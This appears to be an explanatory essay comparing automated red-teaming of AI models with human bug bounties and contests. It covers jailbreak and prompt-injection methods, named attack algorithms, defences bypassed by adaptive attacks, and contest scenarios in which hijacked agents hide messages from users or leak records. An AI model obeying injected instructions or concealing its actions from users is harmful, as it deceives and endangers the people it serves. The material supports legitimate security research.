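# Automated red-teaming of AI systems compared with large bug-bounty programmes

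## What a bug bounty for an AI system does, and what exceeding it would mean

A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report in a system. AI developers run bounties and also sponsor contests in which hundreds of people attack the same models for prizes. Both are forms of red-teaming, which means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. In automated red-teaming, a program, usually a language model, proposes and refines the attacks. Whether such a program can find more than the crowd (all participants in a bounty or contest combined) depends on what one counts, and failures of AI systems are unusually hard to count.

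Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red-teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s. They object that AI developers have since narrowed it. In their view, red-teaming should question a system's design and the organisation around it, and collecting "gotcha" flags is only a small part of that. A bug bounty consists mostly of collecting such flags, so outperforming one is a smaller achievement than red-teaming a system well, though it is easier to measure.

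### What the attackers are after

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid. For example, a developer might train a model never to explain conjuring tricks. The model refuses when a user asks outright how a coin vanishes. But when the user asks for a story in which an old magician teaches an apprentice, the model writes one that explains the trick. Real jailbreaks use similar methods. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) mentions rewording, role-play and indirection, which attackers use to get around rules on self-harm, illicit advice and biological, chemical or cyber risks.

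A jailbreak is narrow if it works for some forbidden requests but not others, as when the magician story works for the coin but fails for the card trick. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across many or all forbidden requests, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) tested for universality by requiring a single prompt to get five biosafety questions answered from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

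Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey. The instructions may be harmless in themselves, but they come from someone without the authority to give them. Suppose a library tells its chatbot to reply only in English. A visitor types a fake notice from the library's technicians asking for replies in French, and the chatbot complies. This is direct injection, in which the user overrides someone with more authority. Developers try to prevent it by training models to rank instructions by source, with the operator above the user and the user above any document or web page.

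In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, without ever talking to the model. For example, a traveller asks an assistant to compare three hotels, and it recommends the one by the station because a guest review contains an instruction for any AI reading it to do so. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built a contest from less trivial cases. In one, a marketing email contains instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Each case, called a scenario, is a fixed test situation with a task, a place the attacker can write to, and a definition of success. In nearly all the contest's scenarios, success also required that the assistant's final reply give the user no hint of what had happened.

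### From scope to payment

*From Reviewers’ Lens* (2025) divides a bounty into four stages: researchers submit flaws, reviewers validate them, the vendor fixes the confirmed ones, and the programme pays. With AI systems, the details of each stage strongly affect what the researchers find.

The company first publishes a scope, which lists the systems and kinds of failure it will pay for. When OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March, the scope included prompt injections that hijack an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser) and make it do harm or leak a user's data. It excluded jailbreaks, apart from occasional private campaigns on particular harms, so someone who merely gets the model to be rude earns nothing.

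The developer next gives participants access, which it restricts for dangerous subjects. Anthropic takes applications, requires a non-disclosure agreement, and then gives participants free use of a model with its live safeguards in place, along with the questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a standing private programme on similar terms in July. Participants choose their own methods and hours and send reviewers a report. The failed attempts behind that report are usually not counted.

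A good report lets someone else repeat the attack. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*, for users of its bounty platform, asks for numbered steps, a proof of concept and a description of the damage an attacker could do. Analysts check validity, severity and scope, typically within two to four business days, and the team at the company running the programme takes roughly another four to ten days to confirm the impact. OpenAI also requires agent hijacks to work at least half the time. A report that passes these checks describes a finding, meaning a failure that someone has checked, that others can reproduce and that lies within the rules of the test.

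Most of the work in a bug bounty is checking which reports describe real flaws, and AI has added to that work. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, describes technology companies flooded with poorly researched, AI-generated reports that make real flaws harder to spot. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes how the code-hosting site GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a similar flood. A large number of AI-generated reports is therefore not evidence that an AI system has outperformed human researchers.

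Reviewers also remove duplicates. Anderson's *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports* gives the usual test for software, which is whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the second. Salesforce pays nothing for a duplicate, even when the earlier discovery was internal. Under rules like this, once a company runs a good automated attacker in-house, outside researchers get nothing for reporting flaws it has already found, so they score lower in comparisons even though their skill has not changed.

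Bounties generally pay more for more severe flaws. OpenAI's security bounty also multiplies the reward for high-quality reports, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic uses a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's forbidden answers are. Participants presumably look for the flaws that pay most, so a bounty's findings reflect its price list as well as the weaknesses of the AI system under test.

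A contest organiser fixes much more in advance. The security company Gray Swan ran the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* with British and American government experts in March and April 2025, releasing new target behaviours every week and concealing the models' names. AI judges ruled on submissions immediately, and participants could appeal to a human. A judge is any program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The rules banned automation tools. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest also released scenarios weekly. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the sandboxes around them, which are sealed environments where a hijacked agent can do no real damage.

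The contest also scored breaks differently from a software bounty. In the 2025 challenge, a break counted once for each combination of user, model and behaviour. If fifty people had used the same trick on the same model for the same behaviour, the contest would have recorded fifty breaks, whereas a software bounty would have paid the first person and closed the other forty-nine reports as duplicates. But a contest can log failed attempts as well as successes, on scenarios that a machine can try later, so it is a much better basis for comparing people with machines.

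### Why AI failures are harder to count than software bugs

MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, the official rules for a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, are meant to prevent one flaw from getting several entries. They work tolerably well because a software bug is in a particular piece of code, and changing that code removes it. Most AI failures can't be located this way. OpenAI excluded them from its security bounty under earlier rules because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but the change may stop nine wordings of an attack and miss a tenth. Anderson's test is inconclusive in such cases.

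Outputs also vary between runs. A language model normally picks its words partly by chance, so the same attack on the same model can work once and fail the next time. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, and many did not work reliably. Even with a threshold like OpenAI's 50%, a reviewer has to estimate the success rate from a handful of tries. If an attack works 40% of the time, and a reviewer runs it five times and accepts it if at least three runs succeed, it will pass about 32% of the time despite being below the threshold. One person who submits one such attack will probably be rejected, but a machine that submits a thousand can expect more than 300 mistaken acceptances.

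The same attack can also be worded in endless ways. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing a fingerprint computed from each text, but this catches only exact copies, because changing even a comma changes the fingerprint. When they looked for near-copies, they found 63 successful attacks by one participant that shared a template and differed only slightly. Together these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so they could be counted as 63 findings, 21, or one. The researchers also sorted all the attempts into 27 broad strategies and noticed that people who repeated a single strategy many times could skew the results. They left those repeats in because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

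Even the standard statistic, attack success rate, is ambiguous. It can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one attack works. In the same contest, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but in 13 of 37 scenarios. Wallace and colleagues use the second measure, which can only rise as the attacker makes more attempts. Both measures are valid, but comparing a person's rate on the first with a machine's rate on the second would be meaningless.

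### Five ways to exceed a bounty

A claim that a machine "found more" than a crowd could mean any of these:

1. It produced more valid findings.
2. It found more failure classes, a failure class being a group of findings that share one technique or cause. Seventy rewordings of one trick count once.
3. It produced more findings of high severity.
4. It found everything the crowd found, plus something else.
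5. It made the same findings sooner, or for less money.

An invented case shows how far these can come apart. A company offers a month-long bounty on the hotel assistant described above, which can also change and cancel bookings. It separately runs an automated attacker for one day. After checking, the tally looks like this:

| Failure class | Worst result | Crowd's findings | Machine's findings |
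|---|---|---|---|
| Review posing as a notice from the booking site | Bad recommendation (minor) | 5, first on day 3 | 70, first in hour 1 |
| Instructions in a second language | Bad recommendation (minor) | 3, first on day 6 | 19, first in hour 5 |
| Instructions in a photo caption | Changed dates (moderate) | 2, first on day 9 | 0 |
| Instructions split across two reviews | Cancelled booking (severe) | 2, first on day 20 | 0 |
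| Text imitating the assistant's own notes | Changed dates (moderate) | 0 | 11, first in hour 9 |

The machine produced 100 findings, compared with the crowd's 12. However, its findings covered three failure classes rather than four, and none were severe, while two of the crowd's were. The machine found one class that the crowd missed but missed two that the crowd found, so it did not find everything the crowd did. It was much faster at finding the two classes that both found, and speed cannot be compared for the others.

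Now suppose a second reviewer decides that the machine's 70 fake notices use three techniques, because some pose as the booking site, some as the hotel and some as a bank. The crowd's five all posed as the booking site. The machine now has five classes to the crowd's four, so it leads on that measure too, although nobody has run another attack. The severe findings and the two missed classes are unchanged. Because the number of classes depends on the rule for separating them, a comparison should fix that rule before anyone sees the results.

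The first meaning is the easiest to satisfy, since a program can keep rewording a working attack. The most demanding is finding everything the crowd found and more, which entails finding more classes under whatever rule the reviewers use. Whether a machine can do this also depends on what the rules let it alter. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker alter only a single tool response or a limited set of files. An attacker confined to one review could never discover the trick that needs two. Even a machine that matched the crowd on every row might have low coverage (the share of all reachable failure classes that a search has found), because both could have missed the same classes.

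### Why developers want automation

Developers say they need speed and volume. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that human exercises take a long time to design and run, and that they cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety that training requires. The second problem is more specific to AI, because developers make models more robust partly by training them on attacks. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model trained on a small set of examples soon learns to resist those patterns but remains vulnerable to new approaches. For training, seventy rewordings of one trick may be useful, even if a bounty would pay for only one. Human attackers are also getting harder to recruit. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack frontier models as the work has become more technical.

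Outsiders can provide independent assessment, which none of the five measures captures and a developer's own attacker cannot offer, whatever its score. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, count such assessment among the purposes of red-teaming because outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest.

Perez and colleagues (2022) were early users of automated attackers. The first systems either prompted a language model to attack or trained one on narrow goals in a few settings. Zou and colleagues (2023) and others used mathematical optimisation to find strings of text that break a target. This method often needs many queries and access to the model's inner workings, and it carries over poorly to new models. Other researchers had programs refine an attack over repeated attempts or sample large numbers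 of variants. Variety remained a weakness. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers often repeated known tactics or produced new ones that failed. Beutel and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by rewarding an attacker for differing from its own past attempts. By 2025 Gray Swan had a trained attacker called Shade, which Anthropic has used in evaluating its models. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, which learned by attacking models that were themselves learning to resist it.

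## Set the human baseline: what large bounties and contests have found

Comparing automated red-teaming with human red-teaming requires knowing how much effort the human participants put in and what they found. Anthropic has published these figures for several bounties, and Gray Swan has published them for two contests.

### The first classifier bounty

In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks against a defence it had not yet released. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the defence, which uses two classifiers, programs that here sort text into harmful and harmless. One checks what the user types, and the other reads the target's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model had written from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The forbidden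 kinds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Eight hundred people applied and Anthropic invited 405. About 183 were active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants knew how the defence was built and had to get ten forbidden questions answered. A language model scored each answer against a checklist of technical points drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as that model's. Payment rose with the number of questions answered. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

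Participants sent in 113 reports, and none got all ten questions answered. Nine reports got acceptable answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes. Only four reports got an acceptable answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 did for the easiest, so an automated system tested on a different ten questions could look much better or worse than these participants just because the questions were easier or harder.

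The defence was also much too strict for a real product. It would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The best reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got the model to write answers so long that they matched checklist items by accident. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers target the weakest component, which here was the evaluation. I expect an automated attacker that learns from such a score to do the same.

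One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the attack relied on a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had triggered a stop.

Nobody timed the participants, so Sharma and colleagues estimated their hours from usage logs. They divided the logs into equal time slots and counted the slots in which each person had used the system. With five-minute slots, queries at 10:01, 10:03 and 10:22 would fill two slots and count as ten minutes. Logs miss the time people spend thinking or drafting elsewhere, so the researchers also paid active participants $50 to report their own hours and used the replies to calibrate the estimate. They arrived at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of that range. Sharma and colleagues warn that people may have overstated their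 hours. The top of the interval is more than twice the bottom, so any comparison of findings per hour is at least that uncertain.

### The public demo and the automated test

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the defence online for a week and let anyone attack it. The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. Anthropic's chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count apparently excludes everyone who failed it.

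Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. On the third day Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to clear every level and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants cleared all eight on the sixth and seventh days. One of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak. Another's method was borderline universal, because it involved feeding the model parts of the last answer, and the other two used methods that Anthropic did not consider universal. Anthropic ended up paying the four a total of $55,000. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words.

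The demo was easier to attack than a live service in two respects. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also kept the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have patched them in a live service.

Anthropic had already tested the defence automatically with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, which combined published tricks, ciphers, translations and rewordings and applied them to ten questions about chemical weapons. Of these prompts, 86% worked on Claude without classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. No single transformation got all ten questions answered, so the automated test found no universal jailbreak. Human participants found one within a week. The most likely reason is that they could see what failed and change it, while Anthropic had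 fixed its prompts in advance. An automated attacker that adapts would not necessarily have this weakness.

The 4.4% also can't be compared directly with the crowd's success rate, because Anthropic had discarded synthetic prompts that failed on a model without safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the queries from the earlier bounty, even a model with no safety training gave a passing answer to only about 16%, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, and the two classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers cut success roughly twentyfold on the synthetic prompts and nearly thirtyfold on the human ones, although the pass marks and classifier versions differed between the two tests.

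### Later classifiers and the standing bounty

In May 2025 Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for an invitation-only bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved participants to the new Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how four successive versions of the defence held up. Participants now had eight questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk finding if it got at least six of them answered in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

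| Version of the defence | Attempts | High-risk findings | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that refers suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| As above, with a check on the target's internal activity as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

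The four universal attacks on the oldest version took an average of 27 hours each, by the participants' own estimates, and the one on the next version took 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the newest version, and its one high-risk finding took 30 hours.

The rate falls from top to bottom, but the counts are small. If the oldest version's rate had still applied, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two versions, replacing four of the questions, raising the maximum reward to $35,000, and paying more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. People may have stopped pursuing attacks that worked on only six questions, which would lower the count even if the defence were no stronger.

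In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third version, with "substantial effort and automated tools". The crowd had found none in 569,000 attempts. This is perhaps the paper's most relevant result for comparing automated red-teaming with crowds, but they don't report the experts' hours or number of attempts, or describe the tools, so it's unclear how much the automation contributed.

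The newest version is at least practical to run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it needs about 1% more compute and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. People attacking it therefore face something close to a real product, unlike the participants in the first bounty.

Anthropic's standing bounty now pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed biological information from its latest model. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has fixed, so outsiders who want a current human baseline have to rely on whatever totals the company releases.

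SC Media reports that a public bounty for Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards also cover cyberattacks, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. It produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on specific, fairly simple tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. But a bounty that finds no jailbreaks is weak evidence that none exist. By July 2026 a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, and Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases.

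Public claims of a jailbreak need checking too. Kovacs reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, Anthropic has since opened another bounty for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and proposed a five-level scale for rating them. Participants face classifiers that Anthropic deliberately made cautious, so they also block many harmless requests that don't look very clearly safe.

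### Contests to hijack agents

Contests produce far more successes than these bounties, largely because a contestant only has to make one agent do one forbidden thing once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the challenge that Gray Swan ran in the spring of 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, for $171,800 in prizes. In one scenario, the attacker had to get another patient's records from an agent acting as a medical clerk. Across all scenarios, more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every behaviour the organisers targeted.

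The paper gives an average success rate of 12.7%, with 27.1% for indirect prompt injection and 5.7% for direct attacks. It divides successes by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. The rate per attempt is only 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). Comparing a machine's rate per attempt with the 12.7% would therefore make the crowd look nearly four times as successful as it was.

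Gray Swan's next large contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, had fewer participants and a stricter definition of success, since attackers usually also had to keep the user from noticing. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. Of their 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen, and left four pilot scenarios out of the main results.

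Attack success rates varied widely between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts, with at least one success in each of the 37 remaining scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest figures, the 0.5% and 13 of 37 given above. Successes came at a fairly steady pace throughout the contest, so a longer one might well have produced successful attacks on Opus 4.5 in more than 13 scenarios.

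Attackers in the Arena could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, but they could write in only one place and had only one turn in which to succeed. The organisers also made attacks easier by asking developers to switch off any separate filters. The Arena therefore tested the models themselves, whereas Anthropic's bounties mostly tested the classifiers around a model. An automated attacker's score on one is a poor guide to how it would do on the other.

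In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn writes that the public contest uses only models with their guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes with models without guardrails, for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements. The public results will therefore miss some of what skilled attackers do.

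### A few people do most of the work

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, made roughly 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. Persistence seems to have mattered at least as much as skill, since a group that stood out mainly for its skill should have had a clearly larger share of the successes than of the attempts. However, the 50 people with the most attempts may not be the same 50 with the most successes. The result is encouraging for automation because a program can easily make more attempts than any person.

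Skill shows up more clearly in the attacks that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in at least three scenarios, and four of those groups each came entirely from one person. The result of Anthropic's demo similarly depended on the team of two. Without them, it would have ended with one borderline case and no clear universal jailbreak, and Anthropic could have reported that hundreds of people had failed.

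The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of a crowd's strength. An automated system that outperforms the entrants in a 464-person contest has mostly outperformed about 50 people, and a different 50 might have done much better or worse. The best participants are also hard to identify in advance. Fredrikson told Kahn that the top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, but he said the number would be shrinking if Gray Swan didn't work to keep them engaged.

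The baseline is not purely human, because some participants in Anthropic's first bounty used other language models to help develop their attacks. The 2025 contest banned automation tools, so it better measures what people can do unaided, but it is also less realistic.

### Attacks travel from strong models to weak ones

An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was made for. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the Arena and ran them on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same pattern in the spring 2025 contest, and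 found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting something basic about how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that participants could refine an attack on an easy model and then try it on a harder one. An attack that finally broke Opus 4.5 might therefore already have broken several others, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the transfer rates. But it would not explain why attacks that work on weak models fail so consistently on strong ones. Someone testing an automated attacker should use the strongest targets available, because success on a weak one predicts very little.

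An automated attacker can also reuse old human attacks, because they often transfer between models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a collection of 4,700 attacks from the 2025 contest, which the researchers replayed on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. A single attack per behaviour broke 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks broke nearly all of them on most models. A program that only replayed this collection would have looked like an excellent attacker in 2025 without discovering anything. It would have done worse against later models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the Arena attacks on Opus 4.5, only 2.5% worked. A fair comparison has to state which human attacks the automated attacker had access to beforehand.

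### People look for what the prizes reward

The first classifier bounty paid for answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Sharma and colleagues note that participants might have found more powerful attacks with more incentive, so the bounty may understate their ability. The 2025 contest gave prizes for the total number of breaks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. The prize for total breaks encouraged contestants to reuse a working trick on as many models and behaviours as possible, which adds few new failure classes.

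The way organisers provide access to models can also distort participants' effort. Anthropic at first gave bounty participants credits for its models, and some apparently used them for other things. Cunningham and colleagues therefore counted queries only from people whose requests the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time, and Anthropic replaced the credits with free access to one designated model. In the Arena, the organisers gave the models random false names, different for each participant, so that nobody could choose a target by its reputation. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers.

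The score an automated attacker is built to maximise guides its search, much as a bounty's price list guides people's. If the bounty paid people for each break and the score rewards variety, the automated attacker may find more classes of failure simply because nobody paid the people to look for them.

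## Build an attacker that searches for failures

Anthropic's 10,000 synthetic prompts were not adjusted when they failed. Most automated attackers that do learn from failure run the same loop, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) divides into four steps. The attacker proposes attacks, scores the target's responses, selects the most promising attacks, and updates whatever it uses to write the next batch.

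```
pool = a few starting attacks
repeat until the stopping rule applies:
    candidates = propose(pool)
    for each candidate:
        reply = target(candidate)
        score[candidate] = judge(reply)
    best = select(candidates, score)
    pool = update(pool, best)
return every candidate that met the definition of success
```

Suppose the target is a recipe chatbot whose operator has told it to answer in one paragraph and never in a list. The attacker is a language model whose task is to make the chatbot write a numbered list. A judge rates each reply from 1 to 10, where 10 means a numbered list with each step on its own line.

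| Round | What the attacker tries | What the chatbot writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks outright for a numbered list | An ordinary paragraph | 1 |
| 1 | Claims to be the chatbot's developer | An ordinary paragraph | 1 |
| 1 | Asks for steps that a cook can follow at a glance | A paragraph with "first" and "second" | 3 |
| 2 | Adds that the cook keeps losing their place | A paragraph with numerals in it | 6 |
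| 2 | Adds that a timer app needs one step per line | Separate lines without numbers | 7 |
| 3 | Combines the lost place with the timer app | A numbered list | 10 |

The third attempt failed, but it came closer than the first two, so the attacker built on it. In round 2 the attacker got halfway in two different ways, and in round 3 it combined them. If the judge had reported only success or failure, the first five attempts would have looked equally bad and the attacker would have had nothing to build on.

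The update in this example pastes the best attempts, with the replies and scores, into the attacker's next prompt. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red this way.

### Search methods and where they stall

The best-known automated attack of 2023 produced gibberish. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, added a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a forbidden request. They looked for a suffix that made the target start its answer by agreeing, because a model that has started to agree usually carries on. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), minimises a loss:

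loss = −log(probability that the answer starts with the agreeing phrase)

GCG uses the target's weights to compute a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if one token replaced another. It shortlists replacements for every position in the suffix, tries a random batch of them, keeps the one that gives the lowest loss, and repeats. Zou and colleagues used it to elicit 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, a small open model. Suffixes built on open models also worked on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on only 2.1% of requests to Claude.

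Gradient methods need the weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. They are also slow. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce a 20-token suffix. The gradient is also a poor guide, because a small change of wording can change a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues consider the current gradient methods unreliable and recommend attacks that work on ordinary text.

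Later in 2023, Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own attempt. PAIR needs access only to the target's replies. But because each attempt builds on the previous one, the attacker can use all its attempts refining a bad idea. Mehrotra and colleagues' Tree of Attacks with Pruning writes several versions of each attempt, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. It can still drop an idea that would have worked after two more changes, and it can take many trials. In a test reported in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), it used 25.4 trials per goal, while Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, used 9.4.

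Genetic search keeps a varied population of attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model called the mutator reads a selection of past attempts, the target's outputs and a critic model's scores, then writes eight new attacks. The program sorts attacks into a grid by length and diversity and keeps only the best in each cell, so a long, polished attack can't replace a short, crude one that might lead to different attacks. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 allowed queries, and results varied greatly between runs. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks, which used known tricks such as encodings, other languages and fake system logs.

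Developers already run several such methods together. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a set of attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future Gemini models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that two of them, one based on persuasive text and one that mostly finds random tokens, worked less often on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite than on the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, it attributes some of Flash-Lite's low rates to the model being less capable. A hijacked assistant must be capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions, and Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the target model is less capable.

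### Twelve defences that had looked safe

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The new attacks succeeded against most of the defences in more than 90% of test cases.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Result of the automated attacks |
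|---|---|---|
| Prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Extra text tells the target what to obey or refuse | Over 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Developers train the target on examples of attacks | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
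| Secret checks: Data Sentinel, MELON | The system runs a hidden test for injected instructions | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and followed the original papers' test procedures, which differed, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. They used genetic search for most of the prompt injections, reinforcement learning for most of the rest, and GCG only against RPO. They also checked the attacks by hand and ran a contest in which human participants broke every scenario.

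The original evaluations were misleading mainly because they used fixed lists of old attacks. Some developers had built their defence using such attacks, so a good score showed only that it stopped the attacks it was designed for. Others had run a general method such as GCG on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. Neither approach imitated a real attacker, who sees what the defence blocks and tries something else.

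Newer models can also look immune to old attacks even when no defence is in place. The standard injection template in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, failed in every scenario on GPT-5 Mini, while the genetic search succeeded in 75% of them. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template worked in 30% of scenarios and the search worked in all of them.

The number of attempts explains part of that gap. The template is a single fixed attack, while the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. Even without learning, an attack with a 0.5% chance of working on each independent try would succeed at least once in 800 tries about 98% of the time. Testing up to 800 unguided rewordings of the template per scenario would show how much the learning added. The search usually succeeded early, after a median of 13 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 on GPT-5 Mini, but these medians exclude the scenarios it never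 broke.

Some defences did help. Spotlighting reduced the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% of scenarios, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 72% to 54%, a large loss given that the search still succeeded about half the time.

In *ASTRA*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 17 published attacks and found that recent defences, including their own, stopped them easily. This seems to contradict Nasr and colleagues, but most of those attacks relied on an unrealistic setting, such as a request for unsafe code inside a piece of fiction, which newer models increasingly recognise. A builder who just assembles published attacks may therefore end up with a weak attacker, even if each attack once worked well.

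### Agents that choose the attacks

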